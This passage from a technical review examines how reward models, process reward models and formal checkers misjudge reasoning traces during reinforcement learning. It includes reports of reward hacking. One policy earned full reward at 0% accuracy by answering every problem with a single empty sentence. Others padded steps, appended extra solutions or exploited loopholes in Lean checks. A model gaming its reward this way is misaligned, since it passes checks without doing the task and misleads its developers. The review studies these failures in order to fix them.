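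Most of the other rewrites change both responses in a pair, so testing with them can fail to reveal a false penalty. If a reward model takes two points off every paraphrased response, the better response still scores higher and the accuracy doesn't change. But in a GRPO group, one nested proof may be compared with several plain ones, and only the nested proof would lose the two points. Wu and colleagues found that some rewrites changed the scores drastically while barely affecting accuracy, and they describe their accuracy losses as a lower bound on the harm.

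Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and left the wrong answers unchanged. The five reward models' accuracy at choosing the correct answers fell by 22.6% on average. Several newer models also penalised correct answers for being wordy. A trace that tries a supposition and then withdraws it often contains phrases that express doubt, so a reward model biased against such phrases could penalise honest backtracking. However, the experiment used only short answers.

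### Can graders follow nested prose?

A grader might also give a nested proof a low score because it misread the proof. Madhusudan and colleagues' study of nested clauses is relevant, but it tests comprehension rather than grading, so any conclusion about graders drawn from it is an inference.

The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly, without and then with extended reasoning. In the implausible sentences, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", world knowledge suggests the wrong answer. The simple questions ask who did what, and the causal ones ask what led to an action or followed from it. Text B has roughly two levels of nesting.

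| Levels of nesting | Questions | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple | 88.4% → 99.5% | 81.8% → 93.4% |
| 2 | Causal | 47.3% → 78.9% | 50.7% → 71.7% |
| 6 | Simple | 80.9% → 94.6% | 43.0% → 91.9% |
| 6 | Causal | 18.0% → 58.8% | 15.6% → 60.8% |

With extended reasoning, the model nearly always correctly identified who had done what, even at six levels. A judge that reasons before scoring should therefore misread Text B much less often than one that answers at once. However, the model still made many mistakes on the causal questions, which are closer to following an argument. A proof could also be easier for a grader to follow than these sentences, because it repeats its symbols and the grader may already know the argument.

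Extended reasoning also introduced new errors. Some models counted the characters in a sentence correctly, then abandoned the right answer as they kept reasoning. In another trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched a bicycle with "cycled around" because that made sense, although the syntax required "orbited".

Human graders may not do better. In a pilot with 24 volunteers, accuracy on plausible sentences was 83% at one level of nesting, 39% at three and 72% at four. Each figure is based on only 18 answers, so the results are weak evidence about people in general.

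### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording by training it to give a response and its paraphrase the same score. Let s be the human score for a response y to a prompt x, and let ỹ be a paraphrase of y written by a language model. Training minimises

$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the reward accurate, and the second penalises any gap between the two versions. With their usual setting of α = 10, a gap of one point adds a penalty of 10. For comparison, they trained another reward model that treated the paraphrases as extra examples with the same human score. The table shows percentage accuracy on the mathematics and programming items.

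| Training | Original items | Rewritten items | Drop | Drop from paraphrases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Equal scores for paraphrases | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Equal-score training reduced the total drop by almost five points, but 1.7 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items. It didn't reduce the drop from paraphrasing, the rewrite closest to turning Text A into Text B, but on ordinary chat that drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points. The training data consisted of open-ended conversations, so training on paraphrases of mathematical solutions might work better.

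They would also carry a risk, because a language model that paraphrases Text B might leave out the condition that p + 2 is larger than 3. Without that condition, the proof has a gap, since 3 is a multiple of 3 and is prime. Equal-score training would then teach the reward model to ignore a missing step. Wu and colleagues concede that they cannot strictly guarantee that their paraphrases keep the meaning.

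### Causal rubrics

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give the same reason for avoiding paraphrases in the main version of their method, Crome. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should determine an answer's reward, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

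To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome takes a pair of answers and attaches an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the two should tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance or rewrite an answer to vary them.

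In one comparison, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items from 85.9% to 94.4%. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, it outperformed the other methods on 21 of 23 rewrites. But much of this improvement reflects higher overall accuracy. In another comparison, the method's accuracy across all items fell from 85.2% to 67.9% when the wording changed, a relative loss of 20%. The relative loss was 22% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, and 26% for standard training.

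The result also depends on which qualities the language model lists. Srivastava and colleagues give clarity as an example. A reward model trained to prefer clearer answers could learn to mark down Text B, and the false penalty would then be part of the design. A developer who wants to grade only logic would have to remove clarity from the list.

### Correcting biases after training

Two other methods leave the training alone and change the reward model's internal activity when it scores a response. Fein and colleagues collect pairs that differ in one property, such as wordy and concise correct solutions. They average the activity for each kind and take the difference, which gives a direction p of length 1. Before the reward model computes a score, they remove the part of its activity h that lies along this direction:

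$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

They tested the correction for length on new GSM8K problems by generating 64 solutions to each and keeping the one with the highest reward. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. In all five models, a similar correction reduced the penalty for expressing doubt.

But a direction can contain useful information as well as bias. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. They also consider the preference for particular models' styles too entangled with content to correct this way.

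Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the reward model's neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then hold these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values.

The table uses RM-Bench to compare this with an earlier method that estimates the effect of length on the reward and subtracts it. The response with the more polished style is the better one in the benchmark's easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs.

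| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM | Length effect subtracted | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| GRM | Neurons fixed | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Length effect subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX | Neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Subtracting the length effect greatly improves accuracy on the hard pairs but greatly reduces it on the easy ones. Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids that loss, but it hardly helps where style misleads the reward model. FsfairX still picks the wrong response in about half of the hard pairs.

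All of these corrections require the developer to name the bias first, and neither study tried to correct for rare words or nested clauses. Fein and colleagues' method would be easier to extend because it needs only paired examples, such as the same proofs written in the styles of Text A and Text B. Crome doesn't require the developer to name the biases, but it does require training a new reward model.

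### Rewarding the style of experts

A developer could reward the style that experts use instead of trying to make a reward ignore style. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chinese legal writing, where good prose may be long and technical. Its Style reward compares a response with real court documents on five statistics: the distribution of legal terms, the distribution of emotional words, the frequency of conjunctions, sentence lengths, and the use of common sequences of three to six words or characters.

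For each statistic k, a program measures the distance d_k from the reference and divides it by s_k, the average distance for a set of high-quality legal texts. The reward is

$$R_{\text{Style}} = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{d_k}{s_k}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The legal texts in that set score −1 on average. A response that is typical in four respects but has sentence lengths three times as far from the reference scores −1.4. It loses the same amount whether its sentences are too short or too long, provided the distance is the same.

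The reward therefore protects intricate style only to the extent that courts write that way. A judgment with long sentences would score better than under a rule that favours short ones, but one with sentences longer than courts usually write would lose reward, however sound its reasoning. A similar reward based on published proofs might well penalise Text B, since few mathematicians write like that.

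The Style reward also favours imitation. A response that matched all five averages exactly would score 0, better than the typical legal text in the set. Shuffling the sentences of a judgment would leave its Style reward almost unchanged, because only the word-sequence statistic depends on their order, and it changes only where sentences meet. Swapping the plaintiff and the defendant in the final ruling would also make little difference.

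Cai and colleagues assess legal content with two rewards separate from Style. The Element reward covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision, and the Chain reward covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning. An LLM judge scores Element, and also scores Chain when a task has no fixed sequence of steps, so these rewards may bring back a preference for familiar wording.

On a test of legal style where guessing gets 50%, choosing by the five statistics identified the better text 79% of the time. A general reward model scored 78.5%, and one trained on LexReward's own style comparisons scored 81.75%. When Cai and colleagues merged their three trained reward models into one, accuracy on style fell to 69.75%.

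They report that reinforcement learning with each separate reward model improved the policy on the corresponding dimension. A policy trained with the Style reward can therefore learn to write more like a court, which could partly offset a Chain judge's bias against long sentences. But the Style reward would give the same bonus to a wrong judgment written in equally court-like prose.

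## Scoring each step with a trained model

An answer-only reward can't separate Text A from Text C, because both end in 3. A process reward model might, because it scores every step and could give a low score to the sentence in Text C which claims that the pattern cannot return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the score of a step as an estimated probability:

$$q_t = P(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t)$$

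Here x is the question and z₁ to z_t are the steps so far. The textbook warns that if the scoring model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Where the step labels come from

Developers train a process reward model on solutions whose steps are labelled right or wrong. For PRM800K, a widely used collection from OpenAI, people labelled the steps of each solution and stopped at the first error. The collection therefore has no labels for later steps, including any that correct the error.

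Human labels are expensive. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* avoids a trained scorer and uses the share of steps that match a worked solution as the reward. A valid solution by another route would match fewer steps and be wrongly penalised.

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, labels steps automatically. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a language model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's label is the share that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75.

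This label measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step follows from the earlier ones. A model that continues from "the pattern cannot return" in Text C will nearly always conclude that p = 3. The invalid step would then get a label close to 1, and a process reward model trained on such labels would learn to score it highly.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, describe two further faults. A correct step can get a low label because the model writing the continuations is too weak to finish the problem, and a wrong step can get a high one because the continuations correct it. When they labelled 1,000 solutions with two models, only 79% of the steps got the same label from both. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer, so long, elaborate solutions probably get the least reliable labels.

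*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a partial fix. It uses a language model to identify successful continuations that explicitly revised the step, and stops counting them in the step's favour. Yang and colleagues instead had a language model judge the steps directly, without continuations. Under their rules, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, but right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

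### The last score or the lowest

To use step scores as a single reward for the whole output, a developer has to combine them. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, match the rule to what each process reward model learned to predict. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the probability of success at each step, so they take its last score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they take its lowest:

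$$R_{\text{last}} = r_n, \qquad R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i r_i$$

If a model could estimate success perfectly, its score at the last step would be 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. This is the same as the answer-only reward, so Text C would get full marks.

The lowest score can expose the bad step in Text C no matter how good the other steps are, but it also penalises a mistake that the policy later withdraws. For example, a trace might begin "Try p = 5, which gives 5, 7 and 9, all prime", continue "No, 9 is 3 × 3, so 5 fails", and then give the proof in Text A. The scores in the table are invented to illustrate the rule, and the advantages assume the three solutions form a GRPO group.

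| Solution | Lowest-scoring step | Lowest score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | No weak step | 0.95 | +1.30 |
| Text A after a withdrawn try | "5, 7 and 9, all prime" | 0.05 | −1.12 |
| Text C | "the pattern cannot return" | 0.40 | −0.18 |

The process reward model in this example scores every step sensibly, since 9 isn't prime. The rule for combining the scores causes the false penalty by ranking a complete proof below an invalid argument. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) relies on the principle that a single wrong step makes the whole chain wrong, and limits it to reasoning without backtracking.

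*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) presents the product of the step scores as the probability that the whole trace is correct. This product penalises length. If every step scores 0.98, it is 0.90 for five steps and 0.55 for thirty. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a policy can raise the average by adding trivial steps. For example, adding four steps that each score 1 to a trace with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 raises its average from 0.6 to 0.87.

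Yang and colleagues tested how much three existing models penalise mistakes that are later corrected. All the solutions they used ended in the right answer, but some contained such mistakes and others had no wrong steps. The table shows how often each model judged the solutions correct.

| Process reward model | No wrong steps | Mistakes later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
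| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

All three rejected more of the solutions that had recovered from a mistake, and MathShepherd's model rejected nearly three quarters of them. The Qwen model did best, which is surprising for a model designed to find errors. A separate test on individual steps suggests that it may have passed the recovered solutions because it missed their mistakes, not because it recognised the corrections. It accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of all the steps it accepted were wrong.

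Skywork's model had the opposite fault in that test, accepting only 35% of the correct steps. The model that Yang and colleagues trained under their own rules was more balanced. It accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build the possibility of recovery into the score. For each step, their model estimates a *break* probability α, that the step spoils a valid argument, and a *repair* probability β, that it fixes or replaces a faulty one. If p is the probability that the argument is currently valid, then

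$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the false claim about 9 has brought p down to 0.05, and the withdrawal has α = 0.02 and β = 0.95. Then p rises to 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95. Using the last value of p as the reward would hardly penalise the detour, but using the lowest value would penalise it as before.

The model learns p from human step labels and from labels for whether the whole solution is correct. A right answer reached through a bad argument, as in Text C, would teach the model that the argument was valid by the end. To reduce such cases, Gan and colleagues use high-confidence examples that a language-model judge helped select.

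### Suppositions judged as claims

Proofs by contradiction raise a different problem, because they contain a false statement that is not a mistake. Text B is a single sentence, so a program that splits traces at full stops would treat it as one step, and the process reward model would give it one score, just as a whole-output reward model would. But if the policy put a full stop after the supposition, the opening step would be "Suppose that some prime p other than 3 existed for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime."

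This step is sound as the start of a proof by contradiction but false as a claim. A scorer that reads the sentence without its context can tell the two apart only by the word "suppose". Even a process reward model that reads all the earlier steps scores this one before the contradiction that justifies the supposition appears. If it gives the step 0.05, the lowest-score rule gives the whole proof 0.05. This follows from how the scores work, not from an experiment. Yang and colleagues tested corrected mistakes, not suppositions, so it is unclear how often real models make this error.

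The risk is easier to see in a reward that explicitly compares each sentence with known facts. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) propose such a reward for questions that come with passages from Wikipedia. A program splits the trace into sentences, and a language model compares each sentence z_j with the passages:

$$f(z_j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{the passages entail the sentence} \\ 0 & \text{the sentence is neutral} \\ -1 & \text{the passages contradict the sentence} \end{cases}$$

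The reward for an output is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average of f over its sentences.

Suppose the question is where a film director was born, and the passages place her birth in Vienna. One correct solution has four sentences, all entailed by the passages, so it earns 1 for the answer plus a sentence average of 1, for a total of 2. Another begins "Suppose she was born in Paris", shows that this conflicts with a date in the passages, and then reaches Vienna. If the verifier labels the supposition a contradiction and the other three sentences entailed, the average is 0.5 and the solution earns 1.5. In a group of these two solutions, the plain one gets an advantage of +1 and the elaborate one −1.

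Li and Ng then adjust the advantage of each sentence. If the output's advantage is A, the rule amounts to this:

- An entailed sentence gets +|A|.
- A contradicted sentence gets −|A|.
- A neutral sentence keeps A.

Training therefore makes a contradicted sentence less likely even when it appears in the best output of its group. The same happens to a supposition unless the verifier classifies it as neutral, as it may do with exploratory remarks such as "Wait".

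The reward can also fail in the other direction, because it compares each sentence with the evidence but doesn't check whether one sentence follows from another. If the evidence included the solution to the prime problem and some basic facts about primes, it would entail nearly every sentence of Text C, including the conclusion, so Text C would score about as well as Text A.

These examples apply the rule to cases that Li and Ng didn't test. They used the factuality reward only on questions with passages, and the answer-only reward on mathematics problems. Training raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, where it had to tell correct answers from fabricated ones, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Training on 8,000 mathematics problems would probably have produced much of the MATH-500 gain by itself. But their method also outperformed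 both answer-only GRPO on the same mixture of questions and a version that used the factuality reward without adjusting each sentence's advantage. The full method's outputs were about as long as those from answer-only training, so the policy doesn't seem to have padded them with easy true sentences.

### Training against a process reward model

A process reward model can look reliable on ordinary solutions and still fail once a policy trains against it. Tiwari and colleagues examined both situations. For the first, they had GPT-4o rewrite solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where each solution goes wrong. Some rewrites changed only the style. Others changed the question so that the solution no longer fitted it, or inserted an unjustified assumption. The table gives the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 7-billion-parameter process reward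 models.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changing the style barely moved the scores, which is encouraging evidence against false penalties. But the rewrites were mild. One turned "Compute the sum of the first three terms" into "Add the initial three numbers together", a much smaller change than turning Text A into Text B. GRPO can also magnify a difference of 0.02 when the other outputs in a group have similar scores.

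The models penalised faulty logic much less consistently. With Skywork's model, inserting an assumption lowered a solution's reward by only 0.15 on average. Qwen's model removed nearly the whole reward from some corrupted solutions and almost none from many others.

The results for unrelated questions are contradictory. The main text says Skywork's model reliably penalises the mismatch, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly misses it. But the appendix gives Qwen's model the larger average drop, and Skywork's average of 0.20 is incompatible with a reliable drop of 0.8. This part of the study therefore can't show which model better detects that a solution answers a different question.

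Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. In one run the reward model was a smaller Skywork model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, and in another it was the Qwen model.

In the Skywork run, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem on a 30-problem test. The policy's solutions became elaborate but remained wrong. Their intricate reasoning earned undeserved reward, although the lowest-score rule can also penalise such reasoning unfairly.

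In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect. A policy can therefore maximise a reward that only penalises mistakes without attempting the problem.

#### How much of the gain was style

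To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing their mathematical content.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that:

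$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

So about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% remained after the rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because a solution can keep its reward by making the kind of claims that the process reward model scores highly, whether or not they are true.

This is consistent with the earlier test, in which rephrasing changed almost nothing, because training *selects* for wording that scores well. In ordinary solutions, a phrase that the process reward model overrates is rare, so it barely affects an average over thousands of rewrites. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 0.2 to the score. Removing the phrase everywhere would lower the average by only 0.0002. But if each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.05, then after 200 updates it appears in about 95% of solutions,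 and removing it lowers the average by 0.19. The process reward model hasn't changed, but most of the policy's solutions now use the few phrasings that the reward model scores wrongly.

Training also makes the policy's text less like the text the process reward model was trained on. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and they link this to large changes in score after small changes in wording. ProcessBench gives some evidence that trained models extrapolate poorly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) summarises its results as showing that trained process reward models do worse than prompted general language models on problems unlike their training data.

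The 43% figure is approximate. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a rephrased version of the untrained policy's solutions, so some of the drop could come from the rephrasing itself. The earlier test suggests that this effect is small, but that test used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, while the training run used the smaller one.

The policy was also small and the problems very hard. It produced so few right answers that even a perfect process reward model might have failed to raise its accuracy. The low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against process rewards in general. The high rewards are still a fault in this reward model, because a good one would have kept them low as long as the solutions were wrong.

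### Process rewards that failed

A process reward can also fail for reasons other than errors in the scorer. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two sets of artificial deduction problems. In one set, the model has to work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices, and answer "Unknown" if a link in the chain is missing. In the other, it has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of logical rules.

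They tried many designs for a process reward:

- They split traces at sentence ends, at line breaks, or at tags that marked each step.
- They scored the steps with an LLM judge, by checking intermediate values against the true ones, or by how uncertain the model was about its tokens.
- They gave the trace and the answer separate rewards, or combined the two with weights.

None of these gave the models a useful signal on either set. Liu and colleagues give no numbers for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any came to working. But the value check's failure is informative, because comparing a stated price with the true one doesn't require a fallible judge.

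A likely explanation is that the models rarely produced a correct derivation that training could reinforce. With an answer-only reward, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every question about prices, which gave them 50% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added a correct derivation to each GRPO group, accuracy rose to 61%, 66% and 99% for the three models. Starting with easier problems also worked for the two larger models. If this explanation is right, a more accurate process reward model wouldn't have helped much.

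Policies have also exploited the way step scores add up. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports three patterns. When the reward did not constrain the format, policies appended extra solutions. When 40% of the reward came from the average step score and 60% from an overall verdict, the number of steps kept growing. When the method divided the step rewards by the number of steps without a further safeguard, policies put the whole solution into one step.

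Taking the lowest score prevents the padding, because an extra good step can't raise a minimum. PURE, a method by Cheng and colleagues, assigns credit by the lowest score for this kind of reason, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists it as a way to suppress reward hacking. But the rule that best resists padding also penalises mistakes that are later withdrawn, so a developer has to weigh one problem against the other.

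*PRPO* (2026) objects that PURE discards most of the information in the step scores. It also argues that even perfectly estimated step rewards are unsafe on their own if training compares them with an average, because a necessary step that scores below that average gets a negative advantage. In a long proof, the tentative opening of a case split could easily be such a step.

### Process rewards that raised accuracy

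Process rewards have worked better when added to an outcome reward. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained a policy model to analyse data over several steps, with rewards from a process reward model called DataPRM. The policy scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two data-analysis tests. It did better on both than a policy trained only on outcomes, which stopped improving after about 200 training steps, by which time its choices had become less varied. With process rewards, the choices stayed more varied and the reward kept rising.

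Gan and colleagues report that their model with break and repair probabilities also gave better results in reinforcement learning than other process reward models, with an average improvement of 2.1% over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. This supports the idea that a process reward model should allow for recovery from mistakes, but the comparison is between two process rewards, so by itself it doesn't show an advantage over answer-only training.

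The best weight for the process reward can change during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a policy to edit videos with software tools, and a judge rewarded good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on mistakes. With a fixed weight, the policy overused these habits. It ran out of turns before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under an outcome-only reward, and scored lower on all but one type of task. The process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the policy reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than under the fixed weight.

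Another approach uses the outcome to determine when step scores count. Gan and colleagues say *VeriGate* uses the process reward model only when the answers in a group give GRPO no signal. Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks, makes the process reward depend on whether the code runs correctly.

Even a simple weighted sum of answer correctness and step scores removes the worst failures in *Reward Under Attack*. Suppose a right answer earns 0.6 and the average step score adds at most 0.4. The empty sentence in the Qwen run and an elaborate solution with a wrong result would then each earn at most 0.4, less than any right answer. If the policy sometimes found the right answer, training would reinforce it.

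But when every answer in a group is right, the step scores alone determine the advantages. A process reward model could then improve on the answer-only reward by ranking Text C below Text A, but this is also where its errors do the most harm. If three proofs average 0.95 per step and a fourth averages 0.80 because it tried p = 5 and withdrew it, GRPO penalises the fourth as heavily as a wrong answer, as it does with small length penalties.

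## Checking the logic with formal tools and proof graders

A *formal checker* tests an argument written in a logical language against fixed rules, so its verdict, unlike a process reward model's, doesn't depend on style. A widely used one is Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that comes with a program to check them. *PhysProver* (2026) trains a model to prove physics theorems, using the simplest reward of this kind, 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise. The reward is also 0 if the proof contains certain keywords, such as "sorry", which lets Lean accept a proof with a gap.

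If a policy wrote Texts A and B as Lean proofs, both would receive a reward of 1, however deeply it nested the second. Some valid proofs still get no reward because developers limit the checking time. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts any check over 15 seconds as a failure, and proofs with many cases may well take the longest. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) saves time by training a model to predict the result of Lean's check, but this brings back the weaknesses of trained scorers. By step 250 of training, two of the weaker predictors accepted 74.1% and 99.6% of invalid proofs. Lean-based rewards can also have loopholes, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a policy exploited some until the developers tightened the check.

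These policies write in a formal language. If a policy reasons in prose, its reasoning must first be translated into a formal language, and wording matters again in that step. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, notes that logical solvers are reliable but need unambiguous input, which ordinary language doesn't provide.

### Text B in formal terms

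Let H be the assumption that p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime and p is not 3. Text B has six steps, not counting the check that 3, 5 and 7 are prime.

| Step | Claim | Assumptions in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose H | H |
| 2 | p leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3 | H |
| 3 | p + 2 is a multiple of 3 above 3, so it is not prime, which contradicts H | H, remainder 1 |
| 4 | p + 4 is a multiple of 3 above 3, so it is not prime, which contradicts H | H, remainder 2 |
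| 5 | Both cases end in a contradiction | H |
| 6 | No such p exists, so 3 is the only answer | None |

The *scope* of an assumption is the part of the argument in which it holds. H holds from step 1 to step 5, and each remainder holds only within its own case. Step 6 withdraws H by the rule

$$\frac{H \vdash \bot}{\vdash \neg H}$$

which means that if H leads to a contradiction (⊥), then H is false, and this conclusion no longer depends on H.

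In Text B, only the grammar of one long sentence marks these scopes, so a translator could overlook "suppose" and record H as a fact. The recorded facts would then contradict one another. A checker that requires all the statements to be consistent would reject the proof, which is a false penalty. One that tests whether each statement follows from the earlier ones would accept any statement after that point, even Text C if the policy added it at the end, because everything follows from a contradiction.

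A translator could also lose the scope of "in which case". Step 3 might then become "if p is a prime other than 3, p + 2 is a multiple of 3", which is false for p = 5. If the translator kept the condition on the remainder but dropped the condition that p is prime, p = 1 would be a counterexample, since p + 2 would be 3. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) found both problems when a language model translated proofs about programs one step at a time. The model mishandled steps that only divided the argument into cases and sometimes left out conditions established earlier, and either error can make a correct step look wrong.

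Text C fails for a different reason. It relies on the facts that 3, 5 and 7 are prime, that 9 and 15 are not, and that primes thin out. These facts would all still hold if 105 were also on the list of primes, but then 101, 103 and 105 would be a later match, so the facts can't rule one out. Texts A and B also use the fact that no multiple of 3 above 3 is prime, which excludes 105.

A checker could still pass Text C if the translator encoded whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the facts that Text C cites. The conclusion is true, so a solver that has the fact about multiples of 3 can prove it without using anything in Text C. A translator that writes Lean proofs could make a similar mistake by filling the gap with the remainder argument, and Lean would then accept a proof that the policy never gave.

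### How often translators change the meaning

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the usual translation errors, which include reversed conditionals, lost negations, confusion of "all" with "some", and omitted or invented statements. Trivial differences in wording can also cause errors. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translator that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, so that a solver treats the two as unrelated. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found missing brackets among the errors in a collection of formal problems, and brackets are one way formal languages mark scope.

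Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean keep their meaning. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to a system built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. The system produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two LLM judges accepted the meaning of only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong, or 23.8% of all the statements. In one, the textbook requires a function to turn every loop into a loop with a certain property. The translation requires only that some suitable loop exists, without connecting it to the original, so the condition always holds.

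Access to Lean's error messages increased the share of well-formed translations by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. A system that repairs a translation until Lean accepts it can end up with a different theorem.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the statements without tools, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. It rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, but two language models reviewed these and classified only four as translation errors, attributing most of the others to mistakes by the judge. The review isn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers. Both translators may also have seen the textbooks in training.

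Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

If a check rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are justified when 1% are wrong. The same effect occurs with a proof grader. As the policy improves and writes fewer wrong proofs, a larger share of the grader's rejections are mistaken, even if its error rates stay the same.

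These tests used single statements, which are easier to translate than nested arguments. *LeanSide* (2026) translates and checks whole student proofs. Of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete, so a reward based on it would have penalised more than a quarter of them.

### Solver checks between steps of prose

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, have the policy translate its own reasoning into code. The policy writes a step in prose, then a short program that calculates a value or tests the step. The tests often use Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. A separate environment runs the program and inserts its output into the trace, and the policy continues from there.

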